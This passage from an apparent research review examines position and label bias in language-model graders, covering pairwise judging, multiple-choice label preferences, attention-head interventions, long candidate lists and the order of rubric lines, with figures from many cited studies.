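| Part of the prompt | No residual connection | 50% residual share |
|---|---|---|
| Opening instructions and question | 52% | 23% |
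| First answer | 36% | 26% |
| Second answer | 12% | 20% |
| Closing instruction | 1% | 30% |

The right-hand column combines the same components as the U in the four-token example, but the peak at the end falls on the closing instruction, and the second answer has less influence than the first. This is only a toy model, and the spikes that Chowdhury found at document boundaries could change the shares in a trained grader. Still, the greater influence of late positions gives no direct reason to expect a grader to prefer the second answer.

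Influence as measured here has a size but no direction, so a token can have a large influence by counting against the answer that contains it. The first answer can therefore have more influence and still lose.

Attention has a similar problem as evidence of preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares how much attention two versions of Llama-3.1-8B gave to their own and each other's responses. Both versions attended more to the stronger version's responses, and each attended more to its own responses than the other version did. The paper suggests that this contributes to a model's preference for its own work. But a model might also attend more to text that is better or more familiar, so the attention could be a by-product of whatever causes the preference.

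A preference for one position can also arise after a model has processed both answers. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a system that uses a model's internal representations to predict which of two replies people prefer. Without a correction for order, it was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred reply came first and 19.2% when it came second. The cause was a constant in the score that favoured whichever reply came first, like the bonus for first place in Yin and colleagues' example. Such a constant can decide the result when two answers are close in quality, even if the grader has read both well.

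The direction of the bias also differs between graders. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their graders chose whichever response came first in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons on average, and whichever came second for 4.2%. The looped-transformer system also favoured the first reply, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the opposite for graders of text summaries. When order affected the verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary both times in 794 comparisons and the first in one. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All of these models write text from left to right, so a causal mask alone can't determine which position they prefer.

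### A liking for labels

An apparent preference for a position may partly be a preference for its label, such as the letter A. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models to separate the two. One of them, Llama-30B, chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8% on questions where each letter was correct equally often.

The researchers grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer, calculated a model's accuracy on each group, and used the standard deviation of those accuracies to measure the bias. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on exam questions, it was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option or the last, only reduced it to 5.1. If the model had mainly preferred a position, shuffling would have spread that preference across all the letters and lowered the figure much more, so most of the bias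 seemed to be towards particular letters. Removing the letters reduced the figure to 1.0.

When the letters were removed, the remaining bias was small in some models and still large in others. Models from the same family, trained on the same data, did not favour the same letters, so the frequency of each letter in the training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the test without letters, GPT-3.5-Turbo also had to write out its chosen option instead of naming a letter, so the new answer format may account for some of the improvement. *Look at the Text* (2024) notes that earlier work on this bias examined only the first token of the answer, and argues that models trained to follow instructions are more robust than such tests suggest.

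The order of labels still affects newer models. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reports that when models sorted texts into ordered categories, reversing the list of categories alone changed 8.5% of GPT-5.4's predictions and up to 19.5% of other models'. The researchers used a setting that makes each model's output repeatable, so the changes were not random variation. The task had no competing answers, so a model can be sensitive to the order of its options even when it isn't comparing two passages.

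The same confusion affects graders. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues note that GPT-4's reported preference for "Assistant 1" could be a preference for the number 1 or for the response shown first. Claude-v1's preference for the first answer, described earlier, fell sharply when the assistants were given different names. A simple test is to show the answer labelled B before the one labelled A. The label is the more likely cause if the grader still favours A, and position is more likely if it now favours B. Researchers who swap the answers but keep the label A first measure both effects together.

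### Reading the second answer in the light of the first

Even with neutral labels, a pairwise prompt treats the two answers differently, because the causal mask lets a grader use the first answer while reading the second, but not the second while reading the first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues identify the causal mask and position encoding as the only operations in a transformer through which answer order can affect the result. They prove that a model gives the same output in either order if it can use each answer equally when processing the other and doesn't use their original positions.

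Suppose one answer dates a treaty to 1648 and the other to 1684. Whichever comes first, the model can detect the disagreement only while processing the second answer, so it may represent that answer as departing from an established date. The second answer could also benefit from its position, for example if it adds a point that the first left out. One-way processing could therefore explain why swapping the answers changes a verdict, but not why a model would generally favour one position.

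A grader that reasons before giving its verdict can partly make up for this, because it can compare both answers as it reasons. But it still relies on a representation of the first answer that it formed before reading the second. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original design for a machine-learning study with a copy that contained a planted flaw. Several models reported less confidence and wrote longer reasoning when the original came second, even on items where they chose correctly in both orders. The order apparently changed how they reached the answer.

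When a model was right in only one order, the original had often come first in that order. In such cases, the researchers checked whether the model had identified the flaw or just guessed correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified it 92.0% of the time, even though its position bias was among the most visible. A simple lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain why it could usually find the flaw but did not act on it in the other order. It may have failed to notice the flaw when the flawed design came first, or a preference may have been strong enough to override it.

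### Tracing the bias inside graders

The most direct evidence comes from changing a grader's internal activity and seeing whether its verdict changes. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) did this with 41 open models in *Opening LLM Judges*. They ranked attention heads by their contribution to position bias. Switching off the top-ranked heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others, by 51%.

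Changing the activity about 58% of the way through the layers was typically enough to reverse a verdict, but the researchers could not read the verdict directly from the model until about 91% of the way through. Much of the processing between these two points seems to happen outside the heads that start it. Mukherjee and Sitaram estimate that 82% of the biased effect is indirect, meaning that components change what later components do rather than adding to the verdict themselves. A popular method that ranks components by their direct contribution therefore often picked the wrong ones. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects of removing each component.

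Mukherjee and Sitaram also asked whether graders that give wrong verdicts lack the information to give right ones. On a benchmark designed so that the worse answer looks better, 50 graders agreed with people 45.6% of the time, even after the researchers averaged over both orders. A small classifier trained on the same graders' internal activity reached 84.6%, and still reached 68.6% after they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. The graders had therefore not lost the information, as a forgetful reader would have. The researchers note that they have not shown whether the graders used it in reaching their verdicts.

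Other studies of graders' internal workings reveal less about order because their graders score one answer at a time. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, found directions in graders' internal representations for seven biases, which include favouring longer answers and those attributed to a strong model but do not include position bias. Moving a representation along one of these directions raised or lowered the score. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies three attention heads that pass an evaluation on to the place where the model writes its rating, whether that rating is a number or a category. This helps explain why the same model can give inconsistent ratings in different formats.

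Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiment shows that particular heads contribute to position bias, but not what those heads respond to. They might respond to the order of the answers, their labels, or how the second answer compares with the first. Repeating the experiment with labels and positions varied separately would narrow this down. At least 46% of the bias remained after the top heads were switched off, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

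## Which positions do graders favour when they compare two or three candidates?

Position bias can change the result of a whole benchmark. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2024) reports that, with ChatGPT as the grader, changing only the order of the answers could make Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions. Later experiments with many more graders usually found a bias too, but the favoured position differs between experiments.

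### Fifteen graders on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments, with over 150,000 verdicts from 15 graders. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, the graders compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna-13B's answer and had to pick a winner. On DevBench, a software-development benchmark, they compared the work of ten models with a human's and could also declare a tie. Each grader judged every pair in both orders.

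In the repetition test described earlier, GPT-4 gave its most common verdict in 97% of repeated runs, so two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 6% of the time. After the two answers swapped places, its verdict changed on 18% of MT-Bench pairs, about three times as often.

Shi and colleagues measure direction by counting the pairs in which the changed verdicts favoured the first slot (*a*) and those in which they favoured the second (*b*). They start from *b* × *b*/(*a* + *b*) − *a* × *a*/(*a* + *b*), which simplifies to *b* − *a*, and rescale it to run from −1, when every pair favours the first slot, to 1, when every pair favours the second. The table gives this score as a lean in percentage points for six of the graders.

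| Grader | MT-Bench: verdict changed | MT-Bench: lean to second | DevBench: verdict changed | DevBench: lean to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | +2 | 17% | −13 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | −12 | 20% | −12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | +1 | 24% | +22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43% | +18 | 77% | +75 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | +30 | 34% | −5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | −5 | 11% | −3 |

Claude 3 Haiku had an extreme lean of 75 points towards the second slot on DevBench, and 77% of its verdicts changed. It therefore favoured the second slot in about 76% of pairs and the first in about 1%. On MT-Bench, 11 of the 15 graders leaned towards the second answer, several of them only slightly.

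Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured the second answer on one benchmark and the first on the other. Each model's preference was small on at least one of the benchmarks, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's reversal is easier to believe. The cause of even that reversal is unclear, because the benchmarks differed in the tie option as well as in subject matter.

### Close pairs and the quality gap

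Consistency was much more strongly related to the quality gap than to length. Shi and colleagues looked for predictors of position bias using stepwise regression, which keeps only the variables that improve a prediction. The lengths of the question and the whole prompt were eliminated, and answer length remained only as a weak predictor of the direction of the bias. This is evidence against the idea that graders change their verdicts because they lose track of long answers, at least at the lengths in these benchmarks.

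The quality gap is calculated from the graders' own verdicts. If a model wins a share *w* of its pairs in both orders, loses a share *l* in both, and the remaining pairs count as ties, its win rate is ½ + (*w* − *l*)/2. The gap is how far that win rate is from ½. Graders were least consistent when the gap was near zero and most consistent when it was large.

Part of this relationship follows from how the gap is calculated. The share of consistent pairs is at least *w* + *l*, which is at least twice the gap, so a gap of 0.4 guarantees at least 80% consistency for any grader. If a grader always chose the first answer, the calculated gap would be zero even between a very good answer and a very bad one. Human ratings of the answers would give a better test.

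The conclusion is probably still right. Shi and colleagues also compared the graders with one another, which depends less directly on whether one grader was consistent with itself. At least 12 of the 15 graders agreed on more than half of the MT-Bench comparisons, and position bias was most common where they disagreed.

In a benchmark by LechMazur, graders compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, so any difference in quality is likely to be small. In the April 2026 announcement, GPT-5.4 has the highest flip rate, at 66%, compared with the median of 45% mentioned earlier. A fair coin would flip on only about half the pairs, so indecision alone can't explain GPT-5.4's rate. A grader with the median flip rate and the average first-pick rate of 63% would choose the story shown first in both orders for about 35% of pairs and the story shown second in both orders for about 10%.

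A flip rate depends on how close the answers in each pair are in quality, as well as on the grader's bias. Suppose a grader adds 0.2 points to whichever answer comes first. Swapping the order changes its verdict whenever the true difference is smaller than 0.2. If the differences in a dataset are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the verdict flips on 20% of pairs. If they are spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4, the same grader flips on 50%. GPT-5.4's flip rate of two-thirds therefore may not hold for ordinary answers, and comparing flip rates across benchmarks is a poor way to tell which grader is more biased.

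### One grader, both directions

Several experiments have used GPT-4o-mini, so it is a good test of whether a grader consistently favours one position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it compared two strong answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On 21 questions, it mostly chose answer A, which was supposedly first. The newer GPT-4.1-mini preferred A on 17, which could easily be chance.

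This result is hard to interpret because the paper describes the order of the answers as random but also treats A as the answer shown first. If the order was random, A's wins are not evidence about position. If A always came first, GPT-4o-mini may still have preferred the A answers because it had written them all, a possibility the paper acknowledges. Quality is a less likely explanation, since the graders gave A an average of 9.3 out of 10 and B 9.4 when they scored the answers separately.

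The experiment is more informative about how verdicts vary by chance. When the researcher repeated the same comparison, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question, and for one question 56% did. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate of disagreement from 13.3% to 2.8%. Rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The result of swapping a close pair once therefore reflects some noise as well as any position bias, and it also depends on the exact prompt.

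In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini compared article summaries from the SummEval dataset at temperature 0. The order of the summaries affected the verdict in 329 comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 908 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All three models tended to favour the second summary. The prompt always called that summary "Assistant B", so a preference for the letter B could explain part of the bias.

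The two papers suggest that GPT-4o-mini favours the first answer on some material and the second on other material, but flaws in the first paper leave room for doubt. Yin and colleagues provide much better evidence because they found both preferences in the same model with the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini picked the first of two resumes in all 192 trials when both were excellent, and the second in all 192 trials when both were weak.

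### First among good options, second among poor ones

Yin and colleagues gave models two kinds of choice. In one, the model acted as a hiring manager and picked the stronger of two candidates for a job as an engineer, nurse, journalist or estate agent. In the other, it picked the better of two paint colours for a child's room. The researchers sorted the options into four quality tiers and confirmed that models chose options from a higher tier over the next tier down more than half the time. They then had models choose between options from the same tier, showing each pair in both orders.

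The table gives first-pick rates at temperature 1. Claude 4 Sonnet took part only in the colour test.

| Options | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours: ideal | 98% | 73% | 72% | 91% |
| Colours: fair | 89% | 15% | 86% | 16% |
| Colours: plain | 31% | 20% | 60% | 4% |
| Colours: harsh | 21% | 15% | 16% | 2% |
| Resumes: best | 100% | 63% | 82% | – |
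| Resumes: good | 23% | 11% | 83% | – |
| Resumes: mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% | – |
| Resumes: weak | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

Every model favoured the first option in the top tier and the second in the bottom tier, but they switched at different tiers. With two good resumes, Claude 3 Haiku already favoured the second, while Llama 3 8B still favoured the first. Averaging GPT-4o-mini's four colour results would give a first-pick rate of about 60%, which looks like a mild preference for the first option but combines two strong preferences in opposite directions.

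Labels are an unlikely explanation. The colour prompt named the two colours in a sentence, and the model answered with a colour. The resume prompt numbered the candidates, but the model answered with a name.

The size of the effect is less reliable than its direction. Yin and colleagues selected pairs in which the model did not consistently prefer either option. At temperature 0, this excluded pairs where the model always picked the same option and kept pairs where it always picked the same position, so the selection almost guaranteed a strong position effect but did not determine which position the model would favour. Each colour tier also had only one pair per model, so something other than quality could have caused a particular result. The resumes are stronger evidence because each tier covered four professions.

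When GPT-4o-mini compared a man with a woman, the order of the candidates affected its choice more than their gender did. It chose the candidate in the position it usually favoured for that tier 92.8% of the time, and it chose the woman 54.8% of the time at temperature 0.

### Breaking ties or overriding a preference

To separate tie-breaking from a real distortion, Yin and colleagues used the temperature test described earlier, showing each order equally often. It sorts preferences into three types:

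| Classification of the preference | Share choosing the preferred option at temperature 0 | Share at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | About 100% | Above 50% |
| Fragile | About 50% | Above 50% |
| Indifferent | About 50% | 50% |

At temperature 0, every model chose the same position at least 98% of the time in every colour tier, so the models seemed indifferent between the colours. At temperature 1, with 600 trials per pair, 8 of the 12 pairs showed a statistically significant colour preference. Llama 3 8B, for example, chose hot pink over burgundy in 65% of trials, but at temperature 0 it would choose burgundy whenever burgundy came second.

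Five of the 12 resume pairs also showed a significant preference, though none of Claude 3 Haiku's did. The researchers found 13 significant results in 24 tests, whereas chance would produce about one at the usual 5% threshold. This is good evidence that position can override a preference. The remaining pairs might be true ties, or the preferences might be too small for 600 trials to detect.

The test depends on the model's own preferences. If Llama prefers hot pink to burgundy, choosing burgundy is a mistake only by that preference. To find out whether position makes graders choose worse answers, researchers need pairs in which one answer is worse for reasons that don't depend on the grader's preferences.

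### Finding a flaw in one order only

*Tampered ML*, published in October 2026, uses 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. Each pair contains a design from a prominent machine-learning paper and a copy to which a language model added one methodological flaw. A typical design was about 1,050 words long, and the change affected about 2% of the text. Graders had to choose the sounder design.

The paper gives each grader two scores, its average accuracy over the two orders and the share of pairs it judges correctly in both. Because the grader must pick one candidate, being right in exactly one order is the same as flipping, so the flip rate is twice the difference between the two scores.

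Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 66% accuracy but was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. It changed its choice when the order was swapped on 871 of the 1,858 pairs (47%) and was wrong in both orders on about 10%. GPT-5.5 changed its choice on only 261 pairs (14%). Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs.

When a grader was right in one order only, it had usually chosen the first design both times. But its correct verdict was seldom a lucky guess. Across 19 models, the grader's explanation identified the planted flaw and why it mattered in 85.5% of the 8,781 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 assessed these explanations, and GPT-5.2 agreed with it on 149 of the 160 cases that the researchers rechecked.

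Some graders gave opposite reasons when the candidates switched places. In one example, a flawed design left certain failures out of a win-rate calculation. The model clearly read the passage describing this in both orders, but it wrote that the exclusion "raises a red flag" when the original design came first and that it addressed the problem "perfectly" when the flawed design came first.

Other results in the paper suggest that graders often fail to give a flaw enough weight even when they can see it. On a harder set of 896 pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more accurate when told that one design contained a flaw. When models scored each design separately, so that order could not matter, they all did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than in pairwise comparison. The drop was smallest for Opus 4.6, the model with the strongest position bias. Seeing both designs together seems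 to help graders, even though it exposes them to order effects.

These flip rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary research proposals, because the researchers removed pairs that some models had solved in both orders. Human reviewers also found that some planted flaws didn't make the design worse, and the researchers estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid. But even without the other 14%, Opus 4.6 would have flipped on hundreds of pairs where one design was better.

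### Three candidates

With three options, Yin and colleagues found the same shift away from first place as quality fell, but two of the models also sometimes preferred the middle option. The table gives the percentage of choices for the first, second and third options at temperature 1.

| Options | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours: ideal | 81 / 16 / 3 | 61 / 32 / 7 | 60 / 16 / 24 |
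| Colours: fair | 55 / 31 / 14 | 0 / 20 / 80 | 40 / 10 / 49 |
| Colours: plain | 3 / 83 / 14 | 4 / 28 / 68 | 21 / 24 / 55 |
| Colours: harsh | 5 / 31 / 64 | 14 / 69 / 17 | 5 / 15 / 80 |
| Resumes: best | 90 / 9 / 1 | 52 / 20 / 28 | 61 / 16 / 23 |
| Resumes: good | 8 / 86 / 6 | 29 / 47 / 24 | 48 / 15 / 37 |
| Resumes: mediocre | 2 / 92 / 6 | 6 / 36 / 58 | 9 / 38 / 52 |
| Resumes: weak | 3 / 82 / 15 | 2 / 24 / 74 | 3 / 35 / 62 |

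GPT-4o-mini chose the middle resume more than 80% of the time in every tier except the best. Among three plain colours at temperature 0, it always chose the middle one. Claude 3 Haiku preferred the middle of three harsh colours but the last of three plain ones. Some of the weaker patterns could be due to chance, including Claude 3 Haiku's results for the best and good resumes.

Llama 3 8B never clearly preferred the middle position. With fair colours it favoured both ends, and at temperature 0 it chose the first and last equally often and never chose the middle. Yin and colleagues compare this with the human serial position effect. But this U-shaped pattern appears in a tier between one where Llama mostly chose the first colour and one where it mostly chose the last, and a mixture of those two preferences would look the same as a single preference for both ends.

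Shi and colleagues also tested lists of three, with four graders on MT-Bench. Consistency fell from 82% to 67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 76% to 68% for GPT-4o, from 62% to 55% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 70% to 34% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. We should expect some decline, because a grader has to pick the same winner in three orders instead of two. A grader that chose at random and never declared a tie would be consistent on half of the pairs but only one in nine of the triples.

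They count every choice other than the first as recency, so their results can't confirm a preference for the middle. A grader that always chose the second of three answers would get the same score as one that always chose the third.

### Does the first option carry extra weight?

Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with a reference point learned in training, and exaggerates how far the option is above or below it. This doesn't explain why two similar options should fare differently. One possible explanation is that the first option also gets extra weight, so good options look better in first place and bad ones look worse. This is an inference from their results, and they did not test it.

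Let the reference point be 5 out of 10, and suppose the model multiplies the first option's distance from it by 1.2:

| Quality of first and second option | Weighted distances from 5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 and 8.3 | +3.60 and +3.30 | First |
| 8.3 and 8.0 | +3.96 and +3.00 | First |
| 2.0 and 2.3 | −3.60 and −2.70 | Second |
| 2.3 and 2.0 | −3.24 and −3.00 | Second |

The model always chooses the first of two good options and the second of two bad ones, even when the other option is slightly better. If models have different reference points, they should switch between favouring the first option and favouring the second at different quality tiers, as Yin and colleagues found.

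The other experiments loosely fit this idea. In *Tampered ML*, graders tended to favour the first design, and the designs came from well-regarded papers. Graders favoured the second summary in SummEval, whose summaries are several years old and may seem poor to a newer model. But nobody has measured where these graders' reference points lie, so one could easily make almost any result fit.

A better test would be to ask the model for the worse of two options instead of the better one. If the model gives the first option extra weight, it should pick the first resume as worse when both are bad and the second when both are good. A model that simply tends to name the first option would name it whether asked for the better or the worse one.

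Researchers could also put the same resume in both places and ask for a separate score for each. If graders give extra weight to the first place, the score there should be more extreme, whether high or low. This would help rule out a simpler explanation, that graders accept the first option if it is good enough and otherwise move on. That rule would produce the same choices without changing how good either option seems. A third test would keep the resumes fixed and change the job from junior to senior. If the reference point rises with the demands of the job, graders should switch from favouring the first place to favouring the second.

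The results with three options are a serious problem for this explanation. If each position has a fixed weight and the options are equally bad, the option in the position with the smallest weight should always win, however bad the options are, because the model gives its faults the least weight. But GPT-4o-mini favoured the middle of three plain colours and the last of three harsh ones, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured the last plain colour and the middle harsh one. Fixed weights can't explain either model's results if both sets of colours are below that model's reference point. The rule of accepting the first good-enough option also fails, since it never makes the middle the most popular of three equal options. Extra weight may therefore explain choices between two options but not among three.

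### The recall predictions

Graders show strong position bias with two candidates in every experiment described here. If they judged candidates from something like human recall, order should make no difference with four or fewer.

Even if each statement in an answer counts as a separate list item, as suggested earlier, the recall explanation doesn't fit the evidence. The prompt in the colour test contained two colour names in a single short question, and the models still chose by position. The weak effect of length in Shi and colleagues' data is also hard to reconcile with this version of the explanation.

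The preference for the middle is a second problem, because people recall the middle of a list worst. GPT-4o-mini preferred the middle of three good resumes, which forgetting a bad option's faults would not explain. Forgetting also seems an implausible reason for choosing the second of three colour names that are still in the prompt.

The grader favours the first of two good answers but the second of two bad ones. This is also the opposite of the effect that Li and Epley attributed to fading memories, in which people favoured the last of several good options and the first of several poor ones. The grader's choice between good answers is more like that of people who taste two identical wines and prefer the first, but that preference alone would not explain why the grader switches when both answers are bad.

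## What happens with longer lists, rubrics and summaries?

The clearest predictions from free recall are for lists of about eight items or more. A grader that worked like a person recalling words would neglect the middle of such a list, and as the list grew it would come to favour the last candidates over the first. Few models follow this pattern. Many favour early candidates more strongly as the list grows, while some favour late ones.

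### Choosing one of 160

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models questions with 5 to 160 possible answers. Each question had one correct answer, and the researchers spread the correct answers evenly across the positions. The table shows where three models' choices fell when they picked a diagnosis from 160 options.

| Model | Options 1–32 | 33–64 | 65–96 | 97–128 | 129–160 |
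|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 13% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46% | 19% | 14% | 14% | 9% |

An unbiased model would make about 20% of its choices from each fifth of the list. These models favor options near the start and show no added preference for those near the end, whereas people recall the end of a long list best. The pattern persisted when the researchers numbered the options backwards, so a bias toward low numbers doesn't explain it.

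Such a strong preference limits how accurate a model can be. Llama made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, but only 20% of the correct diagnoses were there. At least 61% of its choices were therefore wrong, which limited its accuracy to 39% at most.

Part of the preference may arise because models that can't identify the right answer still have to choose one. Phi-4-mini found the right diagnosis 85% of the time with 5 options but only 9% with 160. To test whether position itself matters, Lin and colleagues kept the wrong answers fixed and inserted the right one at different places. Llama chose the right answer less often the later it appeared, and more often kept the wrong answer it had favoured before the insertion. Stronger models sometimes chose the right answer slightly more often when it was very near the end, which is at most a faint recency effect.

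Llama's choices also differ from the wine tasters'. If each new option had the same 30% chance of replacing the current favourite, the last five of 160 would get 83% of the choices (1 − 0.7⁵). Llama's choices would fit a process of comparing each new option with the current favourite only if later options had a much smaller chance of winning.

The amount of attention each option receives doesn't explain the choices either. With 80 passages to choose from, Phi-4-mini gave more attention to the later ones but mostly chose early ones.

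### Items or tokens?

Human capacity is measured in items, while a model's input is measured in tokens. A longer list usually has more of both, so Lin and colleagues tried to separate their effects. On 1,000 questions that required choosing the right passage, increasing the number of passages from 5 to 160 lowered accuracy by 59 percentage points for Phi-4-mini, 33 for Llama and 8 for Qwen3-30B. The researchers then kept the options fixed and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. On average, accuracy rose by 6 points for Phi-4-mini and 1 for Llama, and hardly changed for Qwen. On the diagnosis task, the same filler lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 6.5 points on average.

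The filler test has two weaknesses. The filler was only about half as long as the prompt with 160 passages, and it repeated one short paragraph that described itself as irrelevant. A better comparison comes from a task in which models sorted scientific papers into categories. The category names were so short that a prompt with 160 of them had only about 1,400 tokens, fewer than a single pair of research designs in *Tampered ML*. Choices still shifted towards the start as the number of categories grew, so for these models the number of competing items matters even when there is little text.

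That resembles human memory only in what makes the task hard, since the favoured positions are different. The difficulty also doesn't imply that the models have lost the early or late options. In Li and colleagues' document test, the largest models found an answer among 20 documents about equally well wherever it was. Comparing many plausible candidates seems to be harder than finding the one document that contains a fact.

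The problem also affects a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, which chose the right diagnosis 98.5% of the time from 5 options, 77.5% from 160 and 49.0% from 640. Accuracy alone doesn't show which positions the model favoured, so these results are evidence about list size, not primacy.

### Lists that favour other positions

Recommendation is closer to grading than diagnosis is, because several candidates may be good. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had three small open models rank films or books for a user, showing each list in 20 different orders. For one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, films placed late in the list reached the top five more often than films placed early, whether the list had 15, 25 or 50 films. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, describe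 earlier work that found the opposite, with models more likely to select a relevant item if it was placed early in the prompt.

Bito and colleagues also measured how well the rankings from different orders agreed. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 25 films, τ was between 0.58 and 0.64, so two rankings of the same films disagreed on roughly a fifth of all pairs, compared with about half for random rankings.

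The evidence is less clear on whether inconsistency grows with list length. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025), two consistency scores fell as lists grew from 10 to 30 films, one from 0.67 to 0.47. But a third score, for sensitivity, improved, dropping from 0.22 to 0.16. The longer lists also had more tokens as well as more items, so either could have caused the fall in consistency.

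Pooling several models can make position effects look small. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten answers, each reflecting the values of a different group of cultures. The paper classifies the position effects as negligible by a standard measure, yet the Eastern European answer scored 15.5% in the first position and 6.4% in the eighth. Models with opposite preferences could have partly cancelled each other out in the combined figures.

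A preference for early positions can also reinforce itself if popular items move up the list. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), simulated listeners chose four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Each listener saw how many recommendations every song already had. In 12 of 13 models, sorting the titles by popularity instead of shuffling them moved the recommendations further from those the model made without seeing any counts. Position may be only part of the reason, because the models were also told that the order reflected popularity.

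### Labels, thirds and middles

The widest survey of position effects across tasks uses older models. Guo and Vosoughi (2024), in *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on five tasks with 28 to 77 possible labels, such as the emotion in a comment or the purpose of a bank customer's question. They shuffled the labels for every item. If more than 40% of a model's choices came from one third of the list, they counted it as primacy (first third), a middle effect (middle third) or recency (last third).

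Across all tasks, including three summary tasks, Guo and Vosoughi found primacy in 73 of the 104 combinations of model and task. Human recall predicts both primacy and recency, but only one of the 65 combinations that involved choosing labels met the thresholds for both, which was Solar-70b choosing among 42 types of relationship. Three models favoured the middle third of the emotion labels. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and Guo and Vosoughi acknowledge that the thresholds missed at least one curve that was higher at both ends.

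GPT-4 showed none of these effects in any label task. In the published version of their paper, Guo and Vosoughi (2025) note that more accurate models tend to have smaller position effects. This is partly unavoidable, since a model that always picks the right label from a shuffled list must choose every position equally often.

Their results also cast some doubt on the idea that primacy comes from reading in one direction. They tested four models from the T5 family, which read a prompt in both directions. These models showed position effects about as often as models with a causal mask, and one of them showed primacy in every task. But the original T5 models weren't trained to follow instructions, so some of their choices may reflect a poor grasp of the task.

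### The order of scores in a rubric

The order of the scores in a rubric can affect a grade even when the grader sees only one answer. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, six open models scored single texts from 1 to 5, using a rubric that described each score on its own line. The researchers used ten orders of these lines, so each score appeared twice in every position. If a grader responded only to the text and the descriptions, it would choose the score in each position 20% of the time across the ten orders, however many high or low scores it gave.

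| Grader | Stories: first line | Stories: last line | News summaries: first line | News summaries: last line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first line of the rubric and Gemma-3-27B favoured the last. Gemma would therefore look generous with the usual order from 1 to 5, and severe if the rubric were reversed. Because each score stayed with its description when the lines were reordered, the experiment also separates position bias from a bias toward a particular score, which most experiments with pairs do not.

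The researchers made that separation explicit with a statistical model. The chance of choosing score ℓ in position *s* for text *i* is proportional to

exp(γᵢℓ + βℓ + αₛ)

Here γ is how well the score fits the text, β is a general bias toward that score, and α is a bias toward the position. The typical spread of α was 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B. A difference of 0.72 in α between two positions roughly doubles the odds of choosing one over the other (*e*⁰·⁷² ≈ 2.1), while a difference of 0.15 raises them by only 16%.

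Forgetting a competing candidate cannot cause this bias, because the prompt contains only one text to grade. The only competing items are the score descriptions. Poor use of some descriptions doesn't seem to explain the bias, because it persisted in rubrics with just two scores, where it should then have almost disappeared. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma-3-27B's bias was 0.17 with two scores, 0.07 with three, 0.11 with five and 0.22 with nine. For five of the six graders, the bias was lowest with three or five scores and higher at both extremes. The list layout isn't responsible either, because writing the rubric as prose made the bias about 20% stronger on average.

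The order of criteria has a separate effect on scores. When the graders scored a text on four or six criteria in one prompt, moving a criterion changed its average score in 58 of 60 statistical tests. The gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the grader and the texts, and the largest gap was 0.80. The graders wrote their scores in the same order as the criteria, so each score could influence the ones after it. If they did, this effect would be more like human anchoring than recall.

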